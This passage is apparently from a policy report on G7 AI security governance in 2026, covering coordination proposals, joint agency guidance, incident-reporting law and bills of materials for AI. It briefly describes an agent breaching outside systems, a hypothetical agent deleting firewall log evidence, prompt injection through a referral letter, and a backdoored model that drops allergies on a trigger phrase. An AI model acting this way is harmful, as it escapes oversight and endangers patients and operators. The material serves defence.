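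The chair pointed to existing organisations for the practical work, including the international testing network, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the Hiroshima AI Process and several standards bodies, such as the international ISO/IEC and Europe's ETSI. Cooperation with developers and independent experts would be voluntary, and the statement does not require companies to report incidents.

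On 9–10 November, the G7 foreign ministers acknowledged the scientific and economic promise of frontier models but warned that states and non-state actors could misuse them for cyberattacks and crime, or to obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities. The only follow-up 日本時事新聞 reports is that the ministers will continue discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels.

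Other parts of the same declaration go further. The G7 launched a network of ports with Brazil and South Korea to fight drug smuggling. The ministers also called for cooperation on recovery exercises for satellites and for easier access to repair ships and spare parts for undersea cables. They welcomed projects to strengthen Ukraine's civilian cyber defences, according to FCDO's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026), the English text from Britain's foreign ministry. Foreign ministers can evidently agree on practical measures for digital infrastructure, but they had not yet done so for frontier AI.

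### Four channels, a high-level group or a new organisation

The existing G7 channels divide the work by profession, which is efficient when a problem stays within one profession. For example, a flaw in the AI assistants used by several banks can go to the Cyber Expert Group, whose members know the banks and each other.

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents has entered the computer systems of a bank in Frankfurt, a hospital in Lyon and a telephone company in Osaka. Each of the four groups has part of the information, but none is responsible for combining it.

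Four groups form six pairs, so six sets of contacts have to work that weekend. A single coordinating body would reduce that to four and, more importantly, make someone responsible for calling the meeting.

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would add to the existing channels. The October chair's statement mentions a dedicated high-level group to help coordinate the G7 tracks, including when frontier models cause a serious, fast-moving development that affects several tracks. The members considered the group as one of several options and did not decide to create it. A month earlier, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had proposed an international "technology stability board" to evaluate AI models before release. Solomon discussed it with G7 counterparts on 22 September, a few days after speaking with other G20 countries about AI safety, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with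 G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

The two bodies would solve different problems:

| Situation | Four existing channels | High-level group | Technology stability board |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw affects one sector | Usually enough | Adds little | Adds little |
| An agent enters systems in several sectors and countries | Each group has part of the information | Somebody can call everyone together | Too late to prevent it, though its test results may help |
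| A developer is about to release a model with new hacking abilities | Each country relies on its own tests or the developer's | Could agree on a joint response | Could supply a shared assessment |
| A model causes harm before its release | No group has a clear duty to act | Could coordinate the response | Misses it, unless the board also covers internal use |

The high-level group would cost little, since it needs only a list of names, a secretariat and a rule about who can call a meeting. It could overlap with the sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives, who prepare the summits and already work across all tracks. But sherpas also have to cover wars, trade and energy, and few of them are likely to know much about AI. It might be better to let them appoint the group and keep it small.

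Coordinating ministries within each government is a bigger difficulty. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would have to settle in advance how its ministries work together if it wanted to take part from the start, and the same applies to the other members. If a country's representative has to consult several ministries before agreeing to anything, the G7 has only moved the coordination problem to the national level. Meeting quickly is also of little use if the developer tells nobody for weeks, so the group would depend on reporting rules that the October statement leaves voluntary.

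Canada's proposal is more ambitious. Not every smaller country can afford its own testing institute, and a shared evaluation would give them information they now get from the US government, the UK government or the developers. It could also save companies from repeating similar tests for several governments. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that a body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

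The comparison supports the idea of an international board better than it supports the task Solomon would give it. The Financial Stability Board grew out of a forum that the G7 founded in 1999, and the G20 gave it its present form in 2009, after the financial crisis. This shows that a small group of countries can start a body that many more later join. But the Financial Stability Board brings national authorities together, monitors risks and recommends standards; it does not approve banks' new products. National supervisors have the legal power to examine individual banks, and they do that work.

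A board that tests unreleased models would need more than the Financial Stability Board has. Developers would have to give it access, which most could do only with the US government's consent. It would need expert staff who could earn far more at the companies they evaluate. Its computers would become a target, since they might hold unreleased models or test results that show how to use them in attacks. Members would also have to agree on what happens after a bad result, because otherwise the developer could release the model despite the warning.

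The Medicare case shows a gap in the plan as Solomon described it. The agent was an internal one that OpenAI had not released, so a check before release would have come too late. To prevent such incidents, the board would have to examine how companies test and use models internally. Companies are likely to resist this more strongly than a test of a finished product.

The proposals are compatible. The high-level group would be the sensible first step because the G7 can create it without a treaty, a budget or the developers' consent, and because it already came up in the October discussion. It would not replace independent testing, which the existing national institutes can continue while governments argue about a board. If France does not secure a decision before the end of the year, the choice passes to the United States, whose position on both proposals is the most important because most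 of the developers concerned are American.

### How central the subject is

The leaders' own text is the best evidence against calling AI security a central G7 concern. Only one of the Evian economic statement's 12 paragraphs deals with AI, and that paragraph's last sentence is about quantum technology. In the foreign ministers' declaration, frontier models are 16th of 17 headings.

The G7 had given AI far more attention the year before. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that counts the G7's commitments and checks whether members keep them, found 47 in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI, or 36% of the summit's total, and another 21 in their statement on quantum technologies. With two more from the Canadian chair's summary, AI and quantum made up almost half of all commitments at that year's summit in Kananaskis. An article in *G7 France*, a collection published for the Evian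 summit, still predicted that the leaders would focus on improving AI safety and building strong international governance for AI, so three sentences were a modest result.

Counting commitments favours long lists, however, and most of the 2025 list was not about security. The G7 leaders promised a network of government AI experts, a catalogue of shared AI tools, and help for small firms adopting AI. By the Research Group's count, only eight of the 47 commitments, or 17%, recognised any risk. The 2026 passage mentions risks in its first sentence, and its other two are addressed to cyber specialists. Security therefore makes up a much larger share of what the leaders said about AI in 2026, although they said far less overall, and the eight commitments of 2025 still outnumber the three sentences of 2026.

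The evidence is stronger below the leaders' level. The digital ministers put secure AI at the top of their list in May and held an extra meeting in October on it and one other subject. Finance ministers, cybersecurity agencies and foreign ministers all took up the subject within six months, which is rare for a technical question. Yet the AI security passages of May and June include no funding figure and no deadline for developers. By contrast, the food security part of the foreign ministers' November declaration cites $2.5 billion that the G7 had raised in response to the crisis in the Middle East.

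AI security is a priority for the G7's digital ministers and cybersecurity agencies, but for its leaders in 2026 it was one item on an economic agenda dominated by energy supplies and trade imbalances.

### Scoring the promises

Making a commitment is easier than keeping it, so the G7 Research Group also scores compliance. For each commitment it assesses, a member receives +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The score for the commitment is the average over all members, with the European Union counted as one. To convert it into a percentage:

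percentage = (score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

Suppose five of the eight comply fully with a promise to share information on AI incidents, two have begun, and one has done nothing. The average score is (5 + 0 − 1) ÷ 8 = +0.5, which converts to 75%.

The percentage is more generous than the school mark it resembles. If every member has started work and none has finished, the score is 0, which converts to 50%. The result is also 50% if four members comply fully and four do nothing, although that would be a very different situation for anyone relying on the information.

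A vague commitment is also easier to keep. The leaders asked their finance ministers to "further discuss" AI, and a few meetings would earn a full score even if no bank became safer. A country may also receive +1 for a law it would have passed without the G7. A high score is therefore evidence that governments acted, but weak evidence that the G7 caused the action or that the action worked.

A more useful measure of information sharing would be the number of days between a developer discovering a breach and telling the system's owner. In the Medicare case, the gap was at least 29 days. If governments collected this figure for every serious incident, they could see whether the promises of 2026 had any effect.

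## Agreeing on security rules for building and running AI

The G7 ministers' 2026 texts set no deadline for reporting a breach and contain no instructions for companies, such as water utilities, on securing the AI they buy. The members' cybersecurity agencies have published voluntary instructions of this kind since 2023, usually with agencies from outside the G7. Binding duties differ from country to country, and the strictest come from the European Union.

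### The guidelines of 2023

In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries, including all seven G7 members, endorsed the guidelines. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors.

A hospital that buys an AI system usually cannot see enough of it to judge its risks, and its supplier may have built the system on another company's model. The agencies therefore begin by saying that each supplier should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. If a supplier cannot remove a risk, it should tell its customers and explain how to use the product safely.

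The procedure has four stages. The law firm Reed Smith lists the steps for the last two.

1. **Design.** The organisation confirms that AI suits the task at all. It works out what would happen if the model misbehaved or fell into an attacker's hands, limits the actions the system can trigger, and makes the safest settings the default.
2. **Development.** It checks its suppliers, and it scans and isolates any downloaded model as if it were untrusted code. It records where the training data came from and keeps a clean version to go back to.
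3. **Deployment.** It protects the servers and the model, prepares for incidents, releases the system responsibly and makes safe use easy for the people who work with it.
4. **Operation.** It monitors the system's inputs and behaviour, handles updates securely, and shares what it learns with others.

Much of this is ordinary software security. The parts specific to AI are that model files should be treated as possible attack code, and that changes to training data need the same checks as changes to the program because the data determines behaviour. The wording is loose, though. For example, developers should apply "appropriate" restrictions to what an AI component can do, but two competent engineers could disagree about whether a given system meets that standard.

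### What later guidance added

The agencies have since written about narrower subjects, in changing groups.

| Date | Subject | G7 countries whose agencies signed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Building AI systems | All seven |
| February 2025 | Analysing the risks of AI systems | France, Germany, Italy, UK; Canada joined |
| May 2025 | Data for AI | UK, US |
| December 2025 | AI in operational technology | Canada, Germany, UK, US |
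| 2026 | AI supply chains | Canada, Japan, UK, US |
| May 2026 | AI agents | Canada, UK, US |

Only Britain signed all six documents, and the first is the only one that the whole G7 supports. France, Italy and Japan did not sign the guidance on operational technology or the guidance on agents. A French water company can still use both, but France's national agency has not endorsed them.

ANSSI's risk analysis, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (February 2025), was France's contribution to the AI summit in Paris. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence* announced Canada's support for the analysis and named secure supply chains as one of its aims. Canada then led the supply-chain guidance, which warns organisations to examine outside tools, models and data before adopting them, according to OODA Loop's *International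 Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on AI and Machine Learning*. The Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) takes Japan's participation as a sign that governments no longer regard AI security as a technical problem for individual vendors.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) sets out ten practices for securing data. The most useful for an ordinary company is a chain of signatures, in which whoever supplies a dataset signs it cryptographically and whoever changes it signs the new version. A log records every change, and users can add entries but not alter them. If the model later behaves oddly, the company can see which change came first and who made it.

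The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and its partners also recommend that buyers consider requiring a certificate that a dataset or model contains no *known* compromised data. A supplier could sign this honestly and still deliver a few hundred unnoticed poisoned documents. The certificate is mainly useful after someone discovers compromised data, because it identifies whom to ask about it.

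### A water utility's pump adviser

Suppose a water utility wants AI to tell its operators which pumps to run and warn them when one is about to fail. The closest advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies wrote for owners of critical infrastructure.

At the design stage, the utility first asks whether its existing software could do the job. If not, it sets targets before buying an AI system. In CISA's invented example of a generator, the AI has to give 30 days' warning of a failure, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. Without these targets, the utility could not tell later whether the benefits justified the new risk.

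The utility then chooses a model that predicts from sensor readings rather than a language model. Language models can invent plausible facts, and the agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A predictive model also avoids prompt injection, so the main danger left is false sensor readings.

The adviser's connection to the control network matters more than the model it uses. The control network sends readings to the adviser's server, which cannot open a connection back. The adviser also has no account on the pump controllers. When it recommends starting pump 12, an operator decides whether to give the command. An intruder who takes over the server can therefore give bad advice but cannot start a pump.

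**Development.** Since the utility is buying the system, most of its work at this stage goes into the contract. CISA and its partners suggest terms that an operator can demand:

- a list of the system's components and an explanation of where the model runs;
- notice if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice;
- limits on using the utility's data to train other models;
- operation without a permanent internet connection;
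- a way for the utility to switch the AI features off.

The utility also has to protect the information it hands over. Network diagrams and descriptions of operating sequences stay useful to an attacker for years, and collecting them in one place for an AI project creates a new target.

During deployment, the vendor and the utility test the adviser away from the live system, first in simulation and then with real controllers that aren't connected to the water supply. Operators learn to check its recommendations against an independent source, such as a second gauge or the sound and vibration of the pump.

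They also need to know how often the warnings will be wrong. The agencies advise comparing false alarms with the number of true faults. For example, checking fifty pumps daily means 18,250 checks a year. Suppose five of these coincide with a real fault, and the adviser catches 90% of them.

| False alarms per 100 healthy checks | False alarms a year | True warnings a year | Share of warnings that are true |
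|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 4.5 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 55% |

An adviser that judges healthy pumps correctly 99% of the time would still give operators about 40 false alarms for every true one, and they would soon stop checking. The utility should therefore write the false-alarm rate into the contract, because overall accuracy can be high even when most alarms are false.

**Operation.** The utility logs every input and recommendation under an identity used only by the adviser, so investigators can separate its actions from those of staff. It watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy when conditions no longer match the training data, such as when a new housing estate changes demand. It also decides in advance how poor the advice may become before operators return to the old method, and has them practise that method so they don't forget it.

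Here is how these precautions would work together in an attack:

1. An intruder falsifies a sensor, so that a reservoir that is 90% full appears to be 40% full.
2. The adviser recommends running every pump.
3. The operator compares the reading with a second gauge, sees the difference and rejects the advice.
4. If the operator misses it, a mechanical float switch stops the pumps before the reservoir overflows. The switch has no network connection and no AI.

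The float switch is the most reliable of these protections and is probably older than the control room. Much of the advice on operational technology is to keep such devices when a vendor offers a more sophisticated replacement.

### When the utility adds an agent

The utility might next want an agent that orders spare parts when the adviser predicts a failure. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued by five countries, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether a simpler solution, or dropping a low-value process, would carry less risk.

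Their warnings are mainly about permissions. In one hypothetical case, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts and never reviews that access. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The activity looks normal in the logs because a trusted agent carried it out. In another case, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the evidence in the logs because its permissions allow it to.

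Under this advice, the spare-parts agent has its own identity and a password that expires when the order is complete. It can read the parts catalogue and fill in an order form, but it can't access the pumps, the payroll or its own logs. A person must approve orders above a set price. The utility, not the agent, decides which actions need approval.

Human approval works only if the person has time to think about each order. Someone who has to review 200 orders a day will soon approve them all without checking them, so the utility has to keep the number small by letting the agent handle trivial orders alone.

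The agencies acknowledge that no one can prove much yet. They note that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests, which only partly reproduce real conditions. Until methods improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility over efficiency. The summer's incidents, which came soon afterwards, support that advice.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

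The joint guidance helps organisations of every kind, while the Hiroshima AI Process concentrates on developers of advanced models, whose mistakes reach all their customers. The process began under Japan's G7 presidency in 2023 and produced a code of conduct with 11 actions.

Several of the actions deal with security. Developers should test their systems for risks before release and throughout their life, look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release, and share information about incidents with governments and other companies. The sixth is the most specific. It covers physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and includes securing model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Developers can choose how to carry out these actions, and the G7 cannot punish those that don't.

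The public reports are meant to make up for that. In 2024 the G7's digital officials asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how companies apply the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the resulting framework in February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms.

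According to the guide for participants from Japan's communications ministry (総務省), each report has seven sections: identifying risks; risk management and information security; transparency; governance and incident management; labelling of AI-generated content; safety research; and benefits to society. The company assesses its own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

| Date | Organisations with published reports |
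|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 |
| June 2025 | 20 |
| May 2026 | 25 |
| October 2026 | 31 |

The total rose by 63% in 18 months. As 春夏冬 points out, the number of Japanese organisations was seven at both the start and the end, so the whole increase came from outside Japan.

The last rise came after the OECD launched version 2.0 of the form on 28 May to attract more participants, particularly small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). The first version asked for free text, and the second also has multiple-choice questions, according to 総務省's *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*. More reports don't necessarily mean that more frontier developers have joined, because a small software firm adds as much to the total as a company with dangerous models.

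### What a company's own report can show

Buyers can compare published reports and quote them. If a developer writes that it tests every model for prompt injection before release, a hospital can ask for the results and put the promise into its contract. Publishing a report can also make the company more disciplined, since someone has to check whether the statement is true before signing it off. The structured questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* at least make it harder to omit awkward subjects such as incident reporting.

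But nobody outside the company checks the answers. Two developers could both report security testing when one spent an afternoon on it and the other six months. Companies that expect to look bad can decline to take part, so the reports probably make the industry look better than it is. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) describes the OECD's finding that many organisations use increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate their systems. That finding is based on what the organisations reported, so it is weaker evidence of what they did.

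OpenAI was among the companies whose reports the OECD analysed, and the framework covers incident reporting. The company still took weeks to disclose the Medicare breach.

The reports are also hard to use. In its December 2025 ministerial declaration, the G7 (2025) encouraged the OECD to provide guidance to help users understand them easily.

A few numbers would help more than better explanations, because a false number is easier to disprove than a vague paragraph. Besides how long they took to report breaches, developers could state how many serious incidents they had that year and which outside body tested their security.

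### Turning advice into a test

Technical standards turn advice into requirements that are precise enough for an outsider to check. Requirements usually contain the word "shall", and good ones are specific enough that two testers reach the same verdict. The illustrative requirements below, for the pump adviser, show the difference this precision makes.

| Advice | Testable requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
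| Limit what the AI can do | The adviser shall have no permission to change a controller's settings | Log in with the adviser's credentials and try to change each pump's speed; every attempt must fail |
| Keep a fallback | Operators shall be able to run the station for eight hours without the adviser | Switch it off for a full shift |
| Log the AI's actions | The log shall identify every recommendation and its inputs | Pick 50 recommendations at random and trace each one |

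Testing cannot fully verify some security requirements. For example, no test can prove that an assistant is safe from prompt injection. If 300 attacks chosen at random from one kind all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind would succeed, but a real attacker will look for another kind. Standards for such risks work better when they limit what a successful attack can reach.

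Three sets of standards bodies matter most here.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has the most direct text on AI security. Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and ETSI turned it into baseline requirements for AI models and systems. In December 2025 CISA and its partners still listed these requirements as a technical specification. By May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners could link to a European Standard with the same title. European Standards require approval from national standards bodies, and buyers anywhere can write this one into their contracts.

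ISO and IEC, the two main worldwide standards bodies, publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. An auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, such as whether it assesses risks and assigns responsibility. The certificate does not mean that a particular product withstood an attack.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are jointly writing standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. Companies can depart from the standard, but they must then show compliance by other means. The work fell well behind schedule, which became one of the main reasons for postponing parts of the Act.

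This work helps the water utility less than it should. CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety certification that industrial plants require.

### Where the duties are law

The G7's European members share the most detailed rules, because France, Germany and Italy have to apply EU law.

| Jurisdiction | In force in December 2026 | Voluntary or still to come |
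|---|---|---|
| EU | Security and incident duties for the largest general-purpose models; reporting of exploited flaws in digital products | Security duties for high-risk AI; most other duties for digital products |
| UK | Incident reporting by essential services and cloud providers | AI code of practice; the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| US | California's law on frontier developers; federal rules for sectors such as health care | A general federal law on AI security |
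| Canada | Privacy laws and rules for particular sectors | Code of conduct for generative AI; a bill on critical cyber systems |
| Japan | Privacy law; a 2025 AI law without penalties | Guidelines for AI businesses |

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have had to protect the model and its physical infrastructure and report serious incidents without undue delay. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than a very high amount of computation. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The Commission's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the weights, and two days to first report a serious disruption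 of critical infrastructure.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as AI used as a safety component in the water supply, to withstand poisoned data and deceptive inputs. This requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

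Even then, the rules might not cover the pump adviser. Operators make the decisions and a float switch provides the protection, so the utility could argue that the adviser is not a safety component. That argument would be much weaker for a system that controlled the pumps itself.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is less famous but already has more practical effect. It covers products with digital elements, including software that a customer installs. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of these products have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Their other duties, such as designing products securely and providing security updates, begin in December 2027.

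Outside the EU, governments have mostly avoided general rules on AI security. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Japan's AI law relies on cooperation and public guidance.

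### One flaw in five jurisdictions

A hypothetical vendor sells AI software that drafts discharge letters and is not a medical device. Hospitals in the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan have installed it on their own computers, and the vendor handles some patient data for them. At 09:00 on a Monday, the vendor learns that attackers have used a flaw in the software to read patients' records.

| Place | Whom the vendor must notify | What triggers the duty | Hours |
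|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one platform | Active exploitation of the flaw | 24 for a warning, 72 for details; final report 336 (14 days) after a fix is available |
| EU | Affected users of the software | Active exploitation of the flaw | No fixed number |
| EU and UK | Hospitals for which it handles data | Breach of personal data | "Without undue delay" |
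| US | Hospitals for which it handles data | Breach of health data | Without unreasonable delay, at most 1,440 (60 days) |
| US | The securities regulator, if the vendor is a listed company | An incident that the vendor judges material | Four business days after that judgement |
| Canada (Ontario) | Hospitals for which it handles data | Theft, loss or unauthorised use of health data | "At the first reasonable opportunity" |
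| Japan | The privacy regulator, unless it promptly tells the hospital instead | Leak of health data | About 72 to 120 for a first report; 1,440 for the final one after an attack |

The vendor therefore has to warn the European authorities by 09:00 on Tuesday and send details by 09:00 on Thursday. Hospitals in the EU and the UK have 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell their data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. American hospitals have up to 60 days to tell patients, and the government too if the breach affects 500 people or more.

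If the attackers used the flaw to crash the software and took no data, the rows that depend on a data breach would no longer apply. That would leave the EU's duty and perhaps the one for listed companies. A hospital in Lyon would have a legal right to a warning about the flaw, while one in Toronto or Manchester would depend on its contract or the vendor's goodwill, even though the same attackers could strike it that night.

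Pending laws on incident reporting would narrow the difference. Britain's bill would require the organisations it covers to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72, but it may not cover vendors of installed software. A 2022 American law gives critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report major incidents, but it takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule, and CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025. Canada's bill on critical cyber systems does not cover hospitals.

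If regulators classified the software as a medical device, the EU's duty to report exploited flaws within 24 hours would not apply, because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts such devices. Medical device rules would apply instead, and their reporting requirements depend on danger to patients. The EU and Britain usually allow 15 days to report a serious incident, but ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. The US usually allows 30 days. The more safety-critical product may therefore have the longer deadline, which is hard to defend when attackers can build an exploit within a day.

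It is also unclear what counts as a flaw in an AI product. If a criminal extracts records by hiding instructions in a referral letter, the weakness that allowed it plausibly meets the EU's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability. But every assistant built on a language model has some weakness of this kind, and the vendor may have no complete fix to report. Authorities will have to decide whether each new wording of the same attack starts another 24-hour reporting deadline.

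The European rule would not have covered the Medicare breach either, because it applies to the maker of a flawed product, and OpenAI's agent had found the flaw in someone else's server.

### Voluntary or binding rules

Voluntary guidance can keep up with the technology. The agencies published their advice on agents in May 2026, while the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is still waiting for standards. More countries also sign on to guidance, because no parliament has to vote on it. If nobody can yet measure an agent's security reliably, a law requiring agents to be secure may produce paperwork and a false sense of safety, and small developers would find the cost harder to bear than large ones.

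Fast reporting of unpatched flaws also creates a risk, because the authorities that receive the reports hold a list that intelligence services would want to steal. For this reason, the EU lets its response teams delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

Supporters of binding rules argue that vendors have an incentive to stay silent about flaws, because silence protects their reputation while hospitals and patients bear most of the harm. Customers cannot solve this by choosing safer vendors, since they seldom see what a vendor knows. The agencies themselves made that point in 2023, and it is hard to reconcile with relying on vendors' goodwill. A company that reports promptly may also lose business to one that stays silent, unless both are required to report.

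The argument for law is strongest where a duty is easy to check and does not depend on the state of AI research. Examples are requiring vendors to send a warning within 24 hours, naming a responsible manager and keeping a manual fallback. Defenses against model poisoning and prompt injection change every few months, so guidance and standards suit them better for now.

Governments can also set security requirements as customers, without waiting for legislation. A public hospital or water utility can sign contracts that require the vendor to meet the ETSI baseline, provide a 24-hour warning for every country and give the buyer the right to switch the AI off. The vendor in the example already has to prepare such a warning for the EU, so also sending it to Toronto and Manchester would cost almost nothing.

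## Listing what an AI system is made of

A contract can require a vendor to warn a hospital about a flaw within 24 hours. But the flaw may be in a model the vendor got from another company, and the news may come from a researcher who has never heard of the vendor or the hospital. The hospital then has to find out which of its systems contain that model. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Artificial Intelligence - Minimum Elements*, which lists the information needed to do this. It is the most concrete technical document on AI security the G7 has produced.

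### From software to AI

A software bill of materials is a structured list of the components in a program, like the ingredients list on a food packet. Programmers build much of their software from components that other people wrote. When somebody discovers a flaw in one, an organisation that keeps such lists can search them to find which of its programs contain that component, instead of examining every program.

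The US government first set out what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain in July 2021. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 other agencies co-authored, replaced that text on 29 July 2026 and has 17 data fields. It applies to AI systems because they are software, but it allows an SBOM to omit files that are not code. An ordinary SBOM can therefore leave out model weights and training data, the two parts that matter most to an AI system's behaviour.

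The G7 began to address this gap in May 2025, when the working group met in Ottawa and endorsed what the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security called a "Food for Thought" paper. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that June, proposed broad groups of information, called clusters, and left the details for later. Experts from the agencies, led by Italy's ACN and Germany's BSI, worked them out by consensus between August 2025 and February 2026, adding some clusters and dropping others. Agencies from all seven countries published the result together with the European Commission.

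The working group says the elements are not mandatory and create no standard or legislation. According to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the list will probably change as AI develops.

### Seven clusters and 50 elements

| Cluster | Number | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author of the record, author's signature, version, timestamp, data format name, data format version, tool name, tool version, generation context, dependency relationship |
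| System | 9 | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, intended application area |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input and output properties, training properties, licence, external references |
| Datasets | 10 | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence |
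| Infrastructure | 2 | Software, hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls, compliance, cybersecurity policy information, vulnerability referencing |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, operational performance |

The metadata describe the record itself. Its author may be the company that made the product or a buyer of the software, such as a hospital or a consultant. The "generation context" helps a reader judge a buyer's record, since it indicates whether the author worked from the source code or had to analyse the finished program.

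A software company that already produces SBOMs knows how to fill in about a third of the list. The ten metadata elements and seven of the model elements (name, identifier, version, producer, licence and the two on hashes) correspond to the 17 fields of the general SBOM.

Data flow is probably the most useful system element to a buyer. It covers the outside services the system contacts, so a hospital can see whether patients' notes leave its network. Data usage covers what happens to the notes afterwards, including whether the vendor uses them to improve its model.

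A model's lineage, the earlier models from which its developer made it, is essential for tracing a bad component but has no element of its own. The working group mentions it as an example of what the model description can contain, along with capabilities and known weaknesses. The dependency relationship in the metadata can also show that one component derives from another. If one vendor uses the dependency field and another writes the lineage into the description, a program searching both records may miss the lineage in the second.

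The dataset elements record where the data came from, how it was collected and cleaned, and whether it includes personal or medical information. They have no separate entry for a dataset's version or date, although many datasets keep growing.

The infrastructure cluster covers the software needed to run the system and includes a link to a list of its hardware. The security cluster includes links to known vulnerabilities and to the producer's policy for receiving reports about flaws. The last cluster fits less well with the rest because it includes examples such as uptime and response speed, which can change within an hour and are better suited to a monitoring screen than to a list of components.

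### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash, which reveals whether a file has changed, is a number calculated from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same number. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

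A SHA-256 hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. No publicly known method can construct a second file with the same hash as a given file in any realistic time. If a hospital calculates the hash of its model file and it matches the value in the vendor's record, the hospital can conclude that its file is identical to the one the vendor recorded.

| Result of the comparison | What follows | What does not follow |
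|---|---|---|
| The hash matches the vendor's | Nobody has changed the file since the vendor hashed it | The file is safe |
| The hash matches that of a file known to be malicious | The hospital has the malicious file | An attacker has already used it |
| The hash matches neither | The file differs from both | Somebody tampered with it |

As with poisoned datasets, a matching hash does not rule out a backdoor that was in the model file before the vendor hashed it. A mismatch does not always mean tampering, because compressing a model or converting it to another format also changes its hash.

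The comparison also depends on getting the right hash. An intruder who replaces a model on a download site can also replace the hash displayed beside it. To guard against this, the author digitally signs the record with a secret key, and readers check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the intruder cannot alter the record unnoticed.

### A warning about a base model

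Suppose a hospital uses an assistant called WardNotes to summarise patients' notes for the doctor taking over a shift. Its vendor downloaded an open-weight model, Larch 8B, and fine-tuned it on old handover notes. The hospital runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers. The names, dates and hashes here are invented, and a full record would be much longer.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timestamp of the record | 2 March |
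| System name and version | WardNotes 2.3 |
| System components | WardNotes model, search index of patients' notes, program that runs the model |
| Model producer | The vendor (fine-tuning), Larch Labs (original training) |
| Model description: lineage | Fine-tuned from Larch 8B, version 1.1, file hash 91b0… |
| Model hash value and algorithm | 7c1e…, SHA-256 |
| Dataset provenance: fine-tuning | 40,000 handover notes from three hospitals, without names |
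| Dataset provenance: original training | Unknown |
| Vulnerability referencing | Link to the vendor's security notices |

On 14 September, researchers warn that a download site offered an altered copy of Larch 8B, version 1.1, for nine days in January. The altered model leaves allergies out of its summary when a certain phrase appears in the notes. The warning includes the altered file's hash, 91b0….

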